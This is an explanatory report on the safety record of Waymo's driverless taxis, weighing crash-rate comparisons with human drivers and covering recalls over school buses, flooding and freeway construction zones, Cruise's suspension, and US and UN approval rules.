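Correcting for location matters because robotaxis work mostly in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often per mile. But the data don't allow a similar correction for the time of day.

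Without the correction in the third step, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, but Waymo's reduction would fall only from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not apply this correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to the company.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash reports come from a federal database, and the company publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. A peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), describes an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 56.7 million miles.

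### Evidence from insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report many minor crashes that ordinary drivers wouldn't, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported only 22% of 736 crashes.

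Of the crashes studied, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, which covered about 50 million miles and had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance.

The two comparisons differ most for San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The first figure includes crashes without injuries, which explains part of the difference. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues' rates imply a reduction of 76%.

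The rest depends on which human drivers one compares with. Teoh and colleagues used the rate for the whole urban area, 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's weighting towards busy districts probably explains most of the remaining gap. This weighting is fairer in principle, but Waymo's San Francisco result depends heavily on the weights being right. The 35% figure is also based on only 25 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

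Insurance claims give a separate check because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied claims over 25 million miles of Waymo driving. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports its finding that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars, so newer cars alone don't explain Waymo's advantage. But Waymo took part in the study, and both the study and the IIHS used Waymo's own mileage figures.

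### Criticisms of the comparison

**Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because many of the cars have nobody inside.** *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. In its comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. Counting only occupied robotaxis raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

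Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. A rough calculation supports this. Raising Waymo's injury count in the same proportion as Jang's figures, from 28 to 44, would shrink the reduction from 82% to 72%. Also removing the correction for unreported human crashes would shrink it to about 59%.

**The average human driver sets a low safety standard.** Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Teoh and colleagues note that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo replies that the comparison measures the effect of replacing today's drivers. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they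 drive.

**The driving conditions differ.** Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The human crash and mileage data included faster roads that Waymo may have used less, which could make its cars look safer. But a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. Neither comparison includes appreciable snow, so neither shows how the cars would perform in a northern city's winter.

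**The totals combine many versions of the software.** Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would make the results too imprecise. That is true, but the average over several years could be good even if a recent release is worse at one task.

### Whether expansion raised the crash rate

As a fleet grows, it tends to have more crashes even if each mile becomes safer. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's driverless crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, while the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

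Subtracting Waymo's March 2026 totals from its June totals gives more recent rates. The table shows injury crashes, with the rate per million miles in brackets.

| Area | Up to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 46 (0.57) | 6 (0.52) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 47 (0.70) | 8 (0.52) |
| Los Angeles | 47 (0.91) | 11 (0.72) |
| Austin | 11 (0.70) | 0 (0) |
| Atlanta | 5 (0.93) | 2 (0.62) |
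| All five | 156 (0.71) | 27 (0.53) |

The rate of injury crashes fell in all five areas while the fleet drove another 50.7 million miles. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five, and later corrections to the crash reports could change it, so this isn't good evidence of an improvement. It does suggest that expansion hadn't caused a large rise in the rate.

The newer cities, Austin and Atlanta, also have overall crash rates similar to those of the older ones. Atlanta's seven crashes in 8.6 million miles are compatible with a true rate of 0.33 to 1.67 per million miles, and even the top of that range is far below the human benchmark of 6.44. Atlanta's lack of serious-injury crashes is much weaker evidence of safety, because human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of having none.

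Early results from a new city can mislead. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag points out that the figure was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

These figures cover five areas. Waymo operated in 15 cities by November 2026, and it hasn't published comparable rates for the newest ones.

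### Cruise and other operators

Waymo's results don't necessarily apply to other companies. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless cars mostly in San Francisco until October 2023. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could be due to chance. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo published enough mileage data.

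A single crash ended Cruise's driverless service. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after most collisions, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits the same month.

Jang's study includes every company that reports to the federal database, and examines the mix of crashes instead of their rate. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12% as often as they were struck from behind. Without Waymo, the figure was 14%, but the 95% interval ran from 0% to 45%. Other companies' cars therefore also seem to be struck from behind more often than they strike the vehicle ahead, although the mix of crashes can't show whether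 they crash more or less often than people do.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. A car that illegally passes the bus usually hits nobody, so the violation doesn't appear in a crash rate.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by then and were adding about two million a week. The agency concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

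Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus could set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed this. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. If the August update introduced the fault, most of the 100 million miles were driven with earlier software and are no evidence that the recalled software lacked the fault.

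Waymo told NHTSA that every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November. The Austin school district meanwhile documented 19 illegal passes and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether Waymo had complied and whether it had a software fix.

The fix didn't solve the problem. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, one of which involved a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's finding that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

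A fix that worked should have left hardly any incidents. The incidents after the fix don't show that it made matters worse, though, because the cars ran the faulty release for only about three months, while the period after the fix was longer and the fleet was growing.

Later changes may have helped. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March. But schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it.

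Illegal passes per mile is a poor measure of how often a car fails to stop when it meets a stopped school bus. If a car meets one every 10,000 miles, a rate of one illegal pass per million miles means it illegally passes one in every 100 it meets. Estimating the actual rate per encounter would require the number of incidents, which is confidential in NHTSA's filing, and the number of stopped school buses the cars met. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

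### Flooded streets

The danger of floods was also known in advance. Waymo presented a simulated flooded street in February 2026. A few months later it had to recall its software because, on higher-speed roads, its cars might slow down but still drive into standing water. NHTSA warned that this could cause a loss of control.

Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain. By 20 April it had restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps, while it continued to work on a permanent software fix. Such restrictions can take effect quickly, but they protect people only if the company predicts where and when flooding will occur.

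On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Another Waymo was out of action elsewhere in the city. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused service at around 11 am.

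The restrictions may have kept cars from driving into deep water at speed, but the service still failed in a flood. The car on Oak Street stopped before the water and stayed there, which is nearly the opposite of what the recall described. Stopping is safer for a passenger than driving in, but it can delay an ambulance. A test that counted only cars entering water would have scored the stop as a success.

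Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service again, this time before the rain came (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Pausing early prevents both kinds of failure, but it leaves riders without the service during storms.

### Withdrawing part of a service

Regulators can also restrict one part of a service and leave the rest running. In 2026, Waymo recalled software that could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving while it developed a fix.

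The problem came back after Waymo resumed freeway trips. Three of its cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated incursions despite earlier corrections. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in the construction zone.

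Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. Its service had included them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt in California that year.

Experience on city streets can't replace freeway testing. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, so the 82% reduction it reports isn't evidence about freeway safety. A vehicle that fails at 65 miles per hour also has about seven times the kinetic energy of one that fails at 25, since energy grows with the square of the speed.

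### What approval requires

US federal law doesn't require the government to approve an automated car before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well the software drives. Cars without standard controls, such as a steering wheel, may need an exemption. NHTSA acts mainly after cars are on the road, through crash reports, investigations and recalls.

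California requires companies to get separate DMV permits before testing cars with a driver, testing them without one, or deploying them to the public. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the freeway ban applied to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. KQED reports that the ban will stay in place until the company corrects the problems.

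Many other countries approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, often under UN regulations. UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which requires automated vehicles to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. This standard is higher than the average for human drivers, which includes drunk drivers. The draft also requires manufacturers to manage safety throughout a vehicle's life, monitor it in use, and support their claims with a safety case.

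A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For school buses, part of it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the car stays stopped until the bus turns off its lights and folds in its stop arm.
- **Argument:** the car detects both signals, and no other driving rule can override the stop.
- **Evidence:** results from simulation, a test track and supervised driving, including long stops and partly hidden buses.
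- **Monitoring:** the company counts illegal passes per encounter and reopens the case if there are more than it predicted.

UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should address and calls for independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. A company can therefore combine many kinds of evidence, but it also chooses the claims and thresholds, and an assessor may overlook the same danger that the engineers did.

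Waymo prepares a safety case and describes its crash statistics as a check on that process after release, not as proof that a new version is safe enough. The illegal passes in January 2026 provided a similar check, showing that whatever tests had supported the November fix were insufficient, even though the average crash rate stayed low.

Outsiders can make such checks only if companies publish the necessary data. NHTSA requires robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles, which is why nobody could calculate a crash rate for Cruise. Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised operation. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, warns that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.
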